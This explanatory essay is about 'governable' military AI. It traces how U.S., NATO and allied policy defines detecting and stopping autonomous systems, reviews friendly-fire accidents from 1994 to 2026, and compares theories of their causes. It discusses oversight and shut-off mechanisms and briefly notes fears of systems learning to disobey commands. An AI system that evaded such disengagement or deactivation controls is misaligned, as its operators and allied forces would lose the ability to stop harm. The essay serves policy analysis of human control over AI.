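# Governable military AI: stopping systems that misbehave, and preventing accidents between allied autonomous systems

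## What it means for a military AI system to be governable

A military AI system is governable if its users can notice unintended behaviour and stop it. The term entered defence policy in 2019, when an advisory panel proposed it to the Pentagon as one of five ethical principles for AI. NATO and a wider group of states have since adopted their own versions. The principle covers all military AI, including software that schedules repairs or sorts intelligence reports, but it matters most for machines that move or shoot without a person directly controlling them, because their mistakes can kill within seconds. The principle is harder to meet when several such machines from different countries work in the same place and react to one another.

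In a hypothetical example, three allies defend a harbour together. Nation A patrols the water with uncrewed boats that steer around obstacles. Nation B flies surveillance drones that descend when something on the water moves oddly. Nation C has an automated counter-drone gun on the breakwater. Each country designed and tested its system without the other two. One night, a boat swerves to avoid a drifting log, and a drone dives to inspect the boat. The gun's software classifies the diving drone as an attacker and opens fire, although all three systems are working as designed.

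The first question is whether anyone could have stopped the gun, the drone or the boat in time. The second is what the three countries should expect when their systems respond to each other's movements and no single machine is at fault. Official policy since 2019 deals mostly with the first question, and the answers vary more than the shared word "governable" suggests.

Unintended behaviour is anything a system does that its designers and commanders did not intend, whether or not any part has failed, so it includes the gun's shot. Disengaging a system stops its current action but leaves it on, so the gun would break off its attack but keep tracking. Deactivating a system puts all of it out of action, which in the harbour would also leave the boats without the gun's protection against a real attack. A system's domain of use is the set of tasks, places, times and conditions for which its makers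 designed and tested it. The gun is an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

### The official wordings, 2019 to 2023

The Defense Innovation Board published its *AI Principles* in October 2019. The Board was a panel of outside advisers, largely from technology companies and universities, led by the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt. It proposed that the Pentagon's AI systems should fulfil their intended function "while possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". They should also allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". A footnote extends "harm" beyond injury to people to cover damage to the Pentagon's own infrastructure, communications and ability to make decisions.

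According to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?*, the Board's members added the phrase "human or automated" during the meeting. That morning's draft had said only "disengage or deactivate". One member, Danny Hillis, felt strongly that the word "human" had to appear. Another, a Google vice-president, wanted the Pentagon to be able to shut systems off automatically, and pointed out that the shut-off need not be intelligent. Ordinary if-then software could monitor the less predictable AI. So could a piece of hardware, like the gear on early fighter planes that kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way. Michael McQuade, also on the Board, told reporters that the final language was neutral on whether a person, a simple automatic device or another AI shut the system off. He said the principle required some way to detect that a system was doing something it was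 not meant to do.

The disagreement arose from concerns about speed. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* recounts that the public debate centred on whether a human off switch would force weapons to run slowly enough for people to intervene, which in many cases would defeat their purpose. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the harbour gun fires four seconds after its software classifies a target, and a crew member needs ten seconds to see a mistake and press a button. A human switch then works only if Nation C makes the gun wait six seconds longer, and in that time a real attack drone flying at 40 metres a second would travel another 240 metres. An automatic cut-off adds no such delay, but it catches only the kinds of mistake that somebody foresaw and programmed it to detect.

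The Board also hesitated to demand a complete off switch. In a footnote, it observed that the Pentagon already uses weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that holding AI to a higher standard could constrain the department. Yet it called worries about systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" not unreasonable. The Board compromised by asking for an ability to disengage or deactivate systems, without requiring that ability at every moment of an attack.

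The same footnote mentions "flash crash" behaviour, meaning sudden market plunges in which programs trigger each other's trades. This explains the word "escalatory", since the Board was thinking about AI systems escalating in response to one another. Brookings notes that the Board took the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges as a model for the military. When discussing governability, the Board says a new system might interact badly with legacy systems and adversaries' systems, but it does not mention allied systems.

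The Pentagon adopted the five principles in February 2020, with changes. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* changes "should" to "will", which commits the department to designing systems this way. It replaces "harm or disruption" with the broader "consequences", and drops the words "human or automated" and "escalatory", leaving an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) noted that removing "human or automated" could prove contentious. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, attributed most of the differences to lawyers fitting the language to the department, and maintained that "the spirit and intent" had survived.

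The Board's phrase "human or automated" never guaranteed a human switch, because a system with only an automatic cut-off would also have met it. Cutting the phrase left readers to fill in who acts. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* took the adopted principle to mean that "human operators" must be able to shut a system down, although the sentence names no operator. The removal of "escalatory" seems the greater loss for anyone worried about escalation between machines. "Unintended behavior" still covers it, but the principle no longer contains the one word that pointed designers towards it.

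NATO followed in October 2021 with six Principles of Responsible Use, published with its first AI strategy. Its governability principle repeats most of the American text and adds a requirement for appropriate human-machine interaction. The ending is looser than the American one, since users must be able to take steps when a system shows unintended behaviour, with disengagement and deactivation given as examples. NATO presents the principles as a baseline that gives the Allies coherence and so enables interoperability, the ability of systems from different countries to work together safely and usefully. The principles do not override national obligations, and some Allies already had their own. The Allies thus share a definition of governability, but it does not require Nation B and Nation C to build compatible ways of stopping their systems, or even to tell each other what their systems do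 when stopped.

A similar loosening happened within a single year in the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The February version kept close to the Pentagon's principle that states should design military AI with the ability to detect, avoid, and disengage or deactivate. Under the November version, reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), states should instead implement appropriate safeguards against failures, and those abilities are only examples. The softer text may have been easier to sign. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) records 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, with more in the days after. The declaration is not legally binding.

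### Four abilities, and two things governability is not

All these versions derive from a sentence with four parts. A governable system can fulfil its intended function, its unintended effects can be detected, it can avoid those effects, and somebody or something can stop it.

The first part rules out preventing unintended shots by never letting the gun fire, because the gun would then be useless to the harbour. Whatever Nation C adds to stop the gun has to leave it able to shoot down real attackers.

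The other parts depend on detection, since nobody stops a system they believe is working. Detection requires a record of what the designers and commanders intended and a way to compare events with it. In the harbour, this comparison fails. The gun's sensors indicate a correct interception, and Nation C's crew sees the same picture on its screen. The people who know the drone is friendly are in Nation B's control room, which has no display of what the gun is about to do. The official wordings do not specify whether the system must detect the problem itself or whether its users may do so. Breaking Defense read the Board's draft as requiring self-diagnosis, which it judged to be beyond the AI of 2019. The if-then watchdog described at the Board's meeting needs only fixed limits and a sensor.

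Avoiding an unintended consequence means acting before any harm occurs. A gun does this, without anyone stopping it, when it holds fire because its classification of a target is doubtful. The Board wanted systems in risky uses to recognise when they lack knowledge or have left their domain of use, and it described two responses, asking a human operator for guidance or halting. Which is better depends on the system. A drone can usually wait for an answer, but a gun facing a fast target may have no time to ask.

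Stopping, the last ability, gets the most attention, and the difference between disengaging and deactivating matters here. If Nation C can only deactivate the whole gun, its crew will hesitate to do so in the middle of an attack. A crew that can disengage, cancelling one engagement while the gun keeps running, risks less by acting on a suspicion.

Governability and reliability are separate principles in both the Board's list and the Pentagon's, though people often confuse them. The Board described reliable systems as those that act appropriately, safely and robustly within their domain, and it called for governable design for when systems "move outside of their domain of use". A system can have one quality without the other. A gun that correctly classifies 999 targets in 1,000 is reliable by most standards, but it isn't governable if no one can stop it from firing on the one it misclassifies.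 A drone that drifts off course every day is unreliable, but still quite governable if it returns to base whenever its operator tells it to. In the harbour case, a diving drone may fall well inside the conditions for which Nation C tested its gun, so the gun can behave in unintended ways without leaving its domain. The Board's contrast does not quite capture this possibility, though its discussion of reliability came close when it warned that testing all the combinations of interacting AI systems "may in fact be impossible".

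Governability also differs from having a person approve each action. A human is "in the loop" when the machine waits for approval, and "on the loop" when it proceeds while a human watches and can step in. Requiring approval for every shot may not make a weapon governable if nobody can call off a shot once it is approved, or if the operator approves whatever the screen proposes. An autonomous gun can be governable if the means of detecting misbehavior and stopping the gun are good enough. The Board accepted that humans "cannot be 'in the loop' all the time", but insisted that they remain responsible.

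American policy on weapons follows the same line, though officials sometimes describe it otherwise. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last revised publicly in January 2023, sets design and review requirements for autonomous weapons. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system describes one that attacks without further intervention by an operator. Yet a Pentagon official, in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, cited the directive to support the view that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe practice, but it overstates what the directive requires.

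### Where policy stands in December 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves out the ethical principles. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the six-page document never mentions ethical use, and one section dismisses earlier thinking on responsible AI as "utopian idealism". The strategy also orders officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, which would make ordinary legal limits on force the standard. Defense One found no explicit withdrawal of the older policy on human control, and expected commanders to interpret the result in different ways.

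The "governable" principle, one of the Pentagon's 2020 AI Ethical Principles, still applies to autonomous weapons through the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, at least until a new version drops the reference. In its release on that revision, the Department of Defense listed consistency with the principles among the requirements for weapons that use AI. The Pentagon's web page announcing the principles is now labeled as part of a historical collection, but that label does not repeal them.

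The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum requires military and intelligence AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it restricts who outside the government may be able to disable such systems. The list does not include "governable", and the closest requirement is controllability, which means that users can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed".

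Of the four abilities, this definition explicitly keeps only detection, in the form of monitoring. It covers outcomes as well as operation, much as the 2020 principle covers consequences, so it would cover the shooting down of an allied drone even if the gun's own logs showed nothing wrong. Stopping is only implied, since corrective action could mean cancelling an attack or issuing a software patch the following week. Avoidance has no counterpart in the definition. The memorandum's idea of robustness even conflicts slightly with avoidance, because it includes a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions", where the Board would have had some systems halt or ask for help. Good engineering can reconcile the two, but the memorandum contains no instruction for contractors to try.

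*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, takes a more hopeful view of the definition. It interprets controllability as a requirement on the AI systems themselves as well as the munitions they direct. It argues that the new directive should therefore count any software that selects targets and directs force as an autonomous weapon system. This matters for governability because if one program assigns targets to ten guns, and each gun has its own switch, the program can still send a mistaken order to the other nine after one is switched off.

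The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. No updated directive had been published by early December, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December report on the department's plans for autonomous forces, mentions none. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version. The Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the revision. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of its doctrine on targeting, which covers how the armed forces decide what to fire at, without announcing the change, which became known when Bloomberg News obtained the document.

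According to the Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried in June, that doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns against over-reliance on AI output. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this and the doctrine's forecast can both be true. But once AI initiates an attack and a person only monitors it, that person can control the attack only by noticing a problem and stopping the system, so defining those two abilities loosely becomes much riskier.

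Members of Congress have tried to tighten it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and whether allies had received briefings on such weapons in or crossing their territory. He warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into harming an ally, in the hope that American forces would lose their bases there. Two days before his letter, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft defence bill that goes further than any of the principles. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended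 behaviour and near misses. Requiring manual control would settle by law the question the Defense Innovation Board left open with its "or". Liang judged the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

Armed forces are going ahead before the definitions are settled. Vincent reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

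NATO's language has changed less. Its revised AI strategy of 2024 reaffirmed the six principles, including governability, and no later strategy appears to have replaced it. The revision adds an aim of "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", along with standards, assessment templates and shared testing to put the principles into practice. The allies still lack a common formula for human control. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, counted three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, including the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Crews from Nations A, B and C could each follow their own government's rule and still disagree, with the drone already diving, about whether a person should have had to approve the shot.

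## What past accidents between friendly systems show

Fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is far older than autonomous weapons. No public case matches the invented harbour, but four episodes between 1994 and 2026 resemble it in different ways. In at least two of them, somebody had the time and authority to hold fire or call off the attack but did not, for reasons that would matter even more with a faster machine.

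### Northern Iraq, April 1994

From 1991 an American-led coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters flew into this no-fly zone to check that it was clear, and shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters. All 26 people on board died, including British, French and Turkish officers. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors of the Air Force's own investigation, gives a detailed account.

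The helicopters and the fighters served the same operation, but different people ran them from day to day. The Army's Black Hawks flew for a liaison centre in the Iraqi town of Zakhu. The fighters belonged to the operation's air component, which also ran the AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directed traffic from over Turkey. The air component formally directed the helicopters' movements too, but its daily flight schedule listed them "as required" rather than giving times, and the AWACS controllers did not think of them as part of air operations. No aircraft was supposed to enter the zone before the fighters had searched it, but the Black Hawks were already inside.

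The F-15 pilots twice reported slow radar contacts to the AWACS. The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawk helicopters had left Zakhu, and its screens showed their friendly signals, but nobody told the pilots about them. The helicopter crews could not hear the conversation because their radios were on a different frequency.

The pilots also tried identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that requests a coded reply identifying an aircraft as friendly. For IFF Mode I, the coalition used one code inside the zone and another outside it, and the Black Hawks still had the outside code set. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely flew that way and that nobody had ever corrected them. On Mode IV, which is encrypted and more trustworthy, the lead pilot got a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing on later attempts.

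The general in charge of the Air Force investigation blamed the missing Mode I reply on the wrong code. GAO disagreed, because the lead pilot testified that on some attempts he had used settings that should have displayed any Mode I reply, whatever its code. The code was wrong, but that does not explain the missing reply, and investigators never established why Mode IV failed either.

Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once, the leader looking at them for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. The leader mistook the Black Hawks, which had fuel tanks on their wings, for Iraqi Hind helicopters, which carry weapons on theirs. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman had not positively identified the helicopters but did not say so, and each pilot fired one missile.

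The officer serving as Airborne Command Element aboard the AWACS was listening and had the authority to call the fighters off. About a week earlier, an officer in that post had done so over the objections of F-15 pilots, who at first ignored him. On 14 April, the officer on duty knew about the intercept and was working out what to do if the helicopters were bait in an Iraqi trap. He testified that he did not intervene because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to attacking, and that he had no idea they would act so fast. Standing orders required the pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to him, which would have slowed things down, but they spoke only to a controller. The pilots had no need to hurry. The mission director on the ground thought they could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled, and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone.

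GAO stops short of saying that a direct call to the officer would have saved the helicopters. Still, his case suggests that installing a switch is not enough to make a system governable. He had a working radio, clear authority and a recent precedent, and lacked only the knowledge that the pilots were about to fire.

The remedies were ordinary. Commanders put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades.

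### Iraq and Kuwait, March and April 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks approaching objects, its computer classifies them by flight path and other features, and its crew can launch interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriots were there to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

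In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, not the few Iraq might have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them. The battery's equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

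IFF had failed both in the Tornado and at the battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power supply faults set off no warning in the cockpit. The coalition had procedures for aircraft without working IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the fault. The battery could check the encrypted mode but had not loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which every coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no view of the wider air traffic. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means operating cut off from headquarters, not a machine choosing its own targets.

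The crew had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They did not wait because the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and because the rules of engagement allowed them to shoot in self-defence.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of military software accidents, attributes the error to "ghost tracks": when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the path of a missile that did not exist.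 The crew could in principle have held fire, but they would have checked for a missile on the same screen that showed the false one. Commanders also had a chance to prevent the shootdown in the days after the Tornado's loss, but they could not simply switch the Patriots off, because Iraq was firing real missiles. The batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel separate from the Defense Innovation Board, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software, and accepted that heavy missile attacks would need such a design. Iraq in 2003 was different. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine missiles, which the panel called a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies. (The division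 comes out nearer 4,500.)

The ratio matters because even a very accurate classifier can produce a large share of false alarms when almost everything it tracks is friendly. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms over the whole war. Alongside the nine real missiles, that would have made nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen friendly aircraft. Patriot units actually engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. A crew told to trust the system would have been right most of the time and would still have killed allies. The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the Patriot's major actions, along with the displays, software and training to make that possible.

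### California, July 2025

During a US Navy test off the California coast, an uncrewed boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second uncrewed boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, named the makers as the rival companies Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) judged from the footage that the drifting boat was Saronic's and the moving one BlackSea's. The moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course afterwards. The magazine thought this was the first prominent accident between two uncrewed vessels.

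Officials knew that one boat had stalled, and someone could have stopped or redirected the other before they collided. Nobody has publicly explained why that did not happen or how much time there was to act. The collision also shows that a stopped machine can be a hazard.

The only known account of the cause comes from an anonymous source with direct knowledge, cited by Dawn. The source blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the onboard systems and external autonomy software. The source gave the same explanation for an accident a few weeks earlier, when a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Maritime Executive reports that, in the earlier accident, someone had mistakenly sent a command that started the engine.

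After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of the control software. L3Harris says it stands behind its product. The unit would not discuss the contract, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents, so the pause does not prove that L3Harris's software was at fault.

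### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. The American military's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (CENTCOM, 2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground.

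Within days, suspicion had moved to a Kuwaiti fighter. People familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which an American official said one pilot mistakenly launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

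By these accounts, a human pilot fired at aircraft flown by other humans. The shootdown is therefore evidence about how allies identify one another, not about autonomy. Some commentary has blurred this distinction. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* uses the shootdown in its title to warn about AI, while conceding that the cause may not come to light soon.

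The pilot had several chances to stop. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot would normally interrogate the other aircraft's transponder, go and look if there was no friendly reply, and hold fire without some sign of hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF transponders on. The footage in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) shows the aircraft close together, so if it is genuine, the pilot should have been able to identify the F-15Es by sight anyway. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not, and wondered whether a controller on the ground had wrongly talked the Kuwaiti pilot into the attack. Such a controller could also have called the pilot off after the first missile. Neither government had published an investigation's findings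 by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether anyone tried.

Such accidents also happen within one country's forces. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on its carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the command investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the accident. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot had to eject over the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Allies have all the identification problems of a single force, and they also have separate codes, radios and chains of command.

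### The dispute over causes

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some accidents are inherent in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot easily follow. In a tightly coupled system, one event sets off the next with little time or slack in between. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning that they are unavoidable over the long run, however rare. Good management can only partly help, because the two properties require opposite remedies. Tight coupling requires a central authority that can act at once, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the machinery.

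*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applied this to autonomous weapons. Scharre counts any unintended behaviour as a failure, which would include the harbour gun's shot. He does not claim that such failures would be frequent, and he accepts that autonomous systems may outperform people under normal conditions. He worries about "damage potential", the harm a system can do before a human can correct it, which grows with the danger of the task and the delay before correction.

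In the harbour example, losses depend on how quickly people can stop the gun. Suppose, with invented figures, that six of Nation B's drones are in the air when the gun's software mistakes them for attackers, and that the gun shoots down one every five seconds. If a person must approve each shot and sees the mistake after the first, Nation B loses one drone. If the gun fires freely under supervision, and its crew take 22 seconds to understand what is happening and stop the gun, Nation B loses four. If nobody can intervene, it loses all six. And if Nation C has two guns running the same software, they destroy all six in 15 seconds, before the supervising crew has acted. Scharre calls this last case "mass fratricide", in which a flaw shared by many copies of a weapon shows up in all of them at once. He concludes that testing, design and training can make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate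 them, so armed forces should combine automation with a human fail-safe wherever they can.

Ding, a political scientist, thinks this kind of explanation starts too late, after a system has entered service and years after the important decisions were made. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which a contractor fixes the requirements first, then designs, builds and tests the product, and the people who will use it see it near the end. He expects this method to leave systems with displays that confuse their operators, undetected hazards that users would have spotted, and known faults that have become too expensive to repair.

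The Patriot is one of his main cases. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, told him that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Before the war, testers had also found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in the operators' training.

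Other evidence supports Ding on this point. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a military spokesperson who said that Patriots had targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and had engaged friendly forces in simulation in April 2002. The Defense Science Board said that Mode IV's poor performance was familiar from training, and that the board "remains puzzled" why nobody had properly fixed it. In Perrow's theory, accidents come from surprising interactions. The Tornado's loss did involve tight coupling, with one minute to decide, but the misclassification behind it was no surprise to the people who had tested the system.

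Perrow's account fits the F/A-18 case better, as Ding accepts, because ghost tracks arose only when several radars operated close together and would have been hard to foresee. In Perrow's favor, I would add that the waterfall method does not fully explain the Tornado case either. The silent IFF fault was in a British aircraft, and the missing communications equipment was in transit. Better Patriot software might have compensated for both problems, but it would not have prevented them.

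Ding and the Defense Science Board also disagree about the remedy. The panel asked for more operator control. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have done much better, since the IFF failures left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. The British finding on the Tornado is evidence against his view. The crew did not need to know more, because the classification would probably have changed by itself if they had waited. But if the missile had been real, the same delay could have let it destroy the battery's radar and kill the crew.

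Neither theory explains the 1994 shootdown well. Many parts interacted, and one Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes, but the coupling was loose enough that the fighters had time to go home and refuel. Faulty software was not the main problem either. Officials on the operation blamed poor discipline among the F-15 pilots and a rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown. That seems closer to a third school of thought Ding discusses, which explains safety by an organisation's training, culture and readiness to learn from its failures. However, the problem with the IFF codes resembles Ding's broken feedback. Black Hawk crews had routinely been using the wrong code, and the people responsible for the codes either did not know or did not tell them.

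It is less clear which theory the boat collision supports. If the anonymous source is right, the trouble arose partly from combining one company's boat with another company's software, which either theory could explain. But the collision happened in a test, which is where Ding would want faults to appear, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as an "iterative approach" between operators and industry. On that reading, the damage to the boat was an expected consequence of the method Ding recommends. His example of the method working is flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which its developers repaired within 12 hours with advice from its users. As he concedes, that was a single mission, and the software fired no weapons. The Kuwait shootdown cannot be used to test either theory until its cause is published.

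The difference affects where a buyer of military AI should spend money. Faults of Ding's kind can be found and removed before a system deploys, provided that its users are involved early and somebody pays for the repairs. Perrow's kind will get past any amount of testing, which leaves only noticing quickly and stopping the system. The Patriot suffered from both kinds within two weeks. Ding does not treat them as mutually exclusive, since bad procurement can make a system so complex and tightly coupled in the first place.

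### How little of this concerns fully autonomous weapons

No fully autonomous weapon selected and attacked a friendly target in any of these accidents. Human pilots fired in 1994 and, by all reports, in 2026. The Patriot came closest in 2003, because its software classified targets and its crew had learned to accept the results, but according to the British account, people still launched the missile that hit the Tornado. The boats in California had no crews, but their accident was a collision, not an attack. Their makers were rivals, but both were American, and the test was a single navy's. There has been no public case of autonomous systems from two allied countries harming each other.

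In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", so he had to estimate the risk by reasoning and analogy. Uncrewed systems have since become more common. The Maritime Executive reported that BlackSea had delivered more than 100 boats of the type involved in the collision by August 2025. Public evidence about failures has not grown as quickly. The public has seen only a short unclassified summary of the Defense Science Board's report on the Patriot, and none of the Kuwait findings. The collision off California became public because Reuters obtained the videos. The absence of a known accident between allied autonomous systems is therefore weak evidence that they are safe together. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill would improve the American record, but it would help Nations B and C only if the Pentagon let them read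 it.

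## Setting limits and noticing when a system leaves them

To detect unintended behaviour, a machine needs its commander's intentions written as things it can measure. A human gunner understands an order to destroy attacking drones without endangering allies, but software needs numbers. In the harbour example, Nation C's commander might let the gun fire only at small uncrewed aircraft that approach the breakwater faster than 20 metres a second, within 1,500 metres, between sunset and sunrise. The gun might have to stop after three engagements until its crew renews permission, and might never fire when a friendly vessel or aircraft is within 200 metres of its line of fire. (All the harbour figures are invented.)

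Some of these limits are much easier to check than others. The system can check the time with a clock and the number of engagements with a counter, and radar measures speed and distance well. Checking the target type depends on the gun's own classifier, which is the component most likely to be wrong. Checking the distance from friendly forces requires knowing which forces are friendly. Nation C's software would keep its shots 200 metres clear of every friendly aircraft on its list, but Nation B's drone is not on the list.

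Translating the order into software also loses part of it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meaningful Human Command* that a commander's intent in Australian doctrine covers an operation's purpose, method and end state. They think intent can set bounds on what a machine may do, though they accept that the confusion of battle makes them less effective. Limits on time, place and targets mostly capture the method and leave out the purpose, which a human subordinate would use to judge an unforeseen case.

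In 2023, Devitt proposed that commanders write "advance control directives" that fix what a system may do in a range of scenarios. The idea borrows from medicine, where patients can record in advance which treatments they would accept. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe the same kind of control from the viewpoint of a British defence laboratory, with bounds on time, area and behaviour, pre-programmed responses to particular situations, and criteria for aborting. They warn that control in advance puts a heavier burden on mission planners, who must anticipate the legal and moral problems that an operator would otherwise handle on the spot.

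Even a well-chosen limit can go out of date during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm could stay inside its approved area and hunt for individual tanks, but the commander who approved an attack on the formation probably did not approve that.

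### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 turns some of this into design rules. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operators intended, and within other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The directive leaves specific limits to each programme, and sets no maximum number of attacks or minimum distance from friendly forces.

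The stop-or-ask rule suits a loitering munition, which circles while it looks for a target and may search for too long or drift too far. The rule helps much less with a fast defensive weapon. If the harbour gun takes three seconds to shoot down the drone at a range of 600 metres, it finishes well within its time and area limits, so it never triggers the rule.

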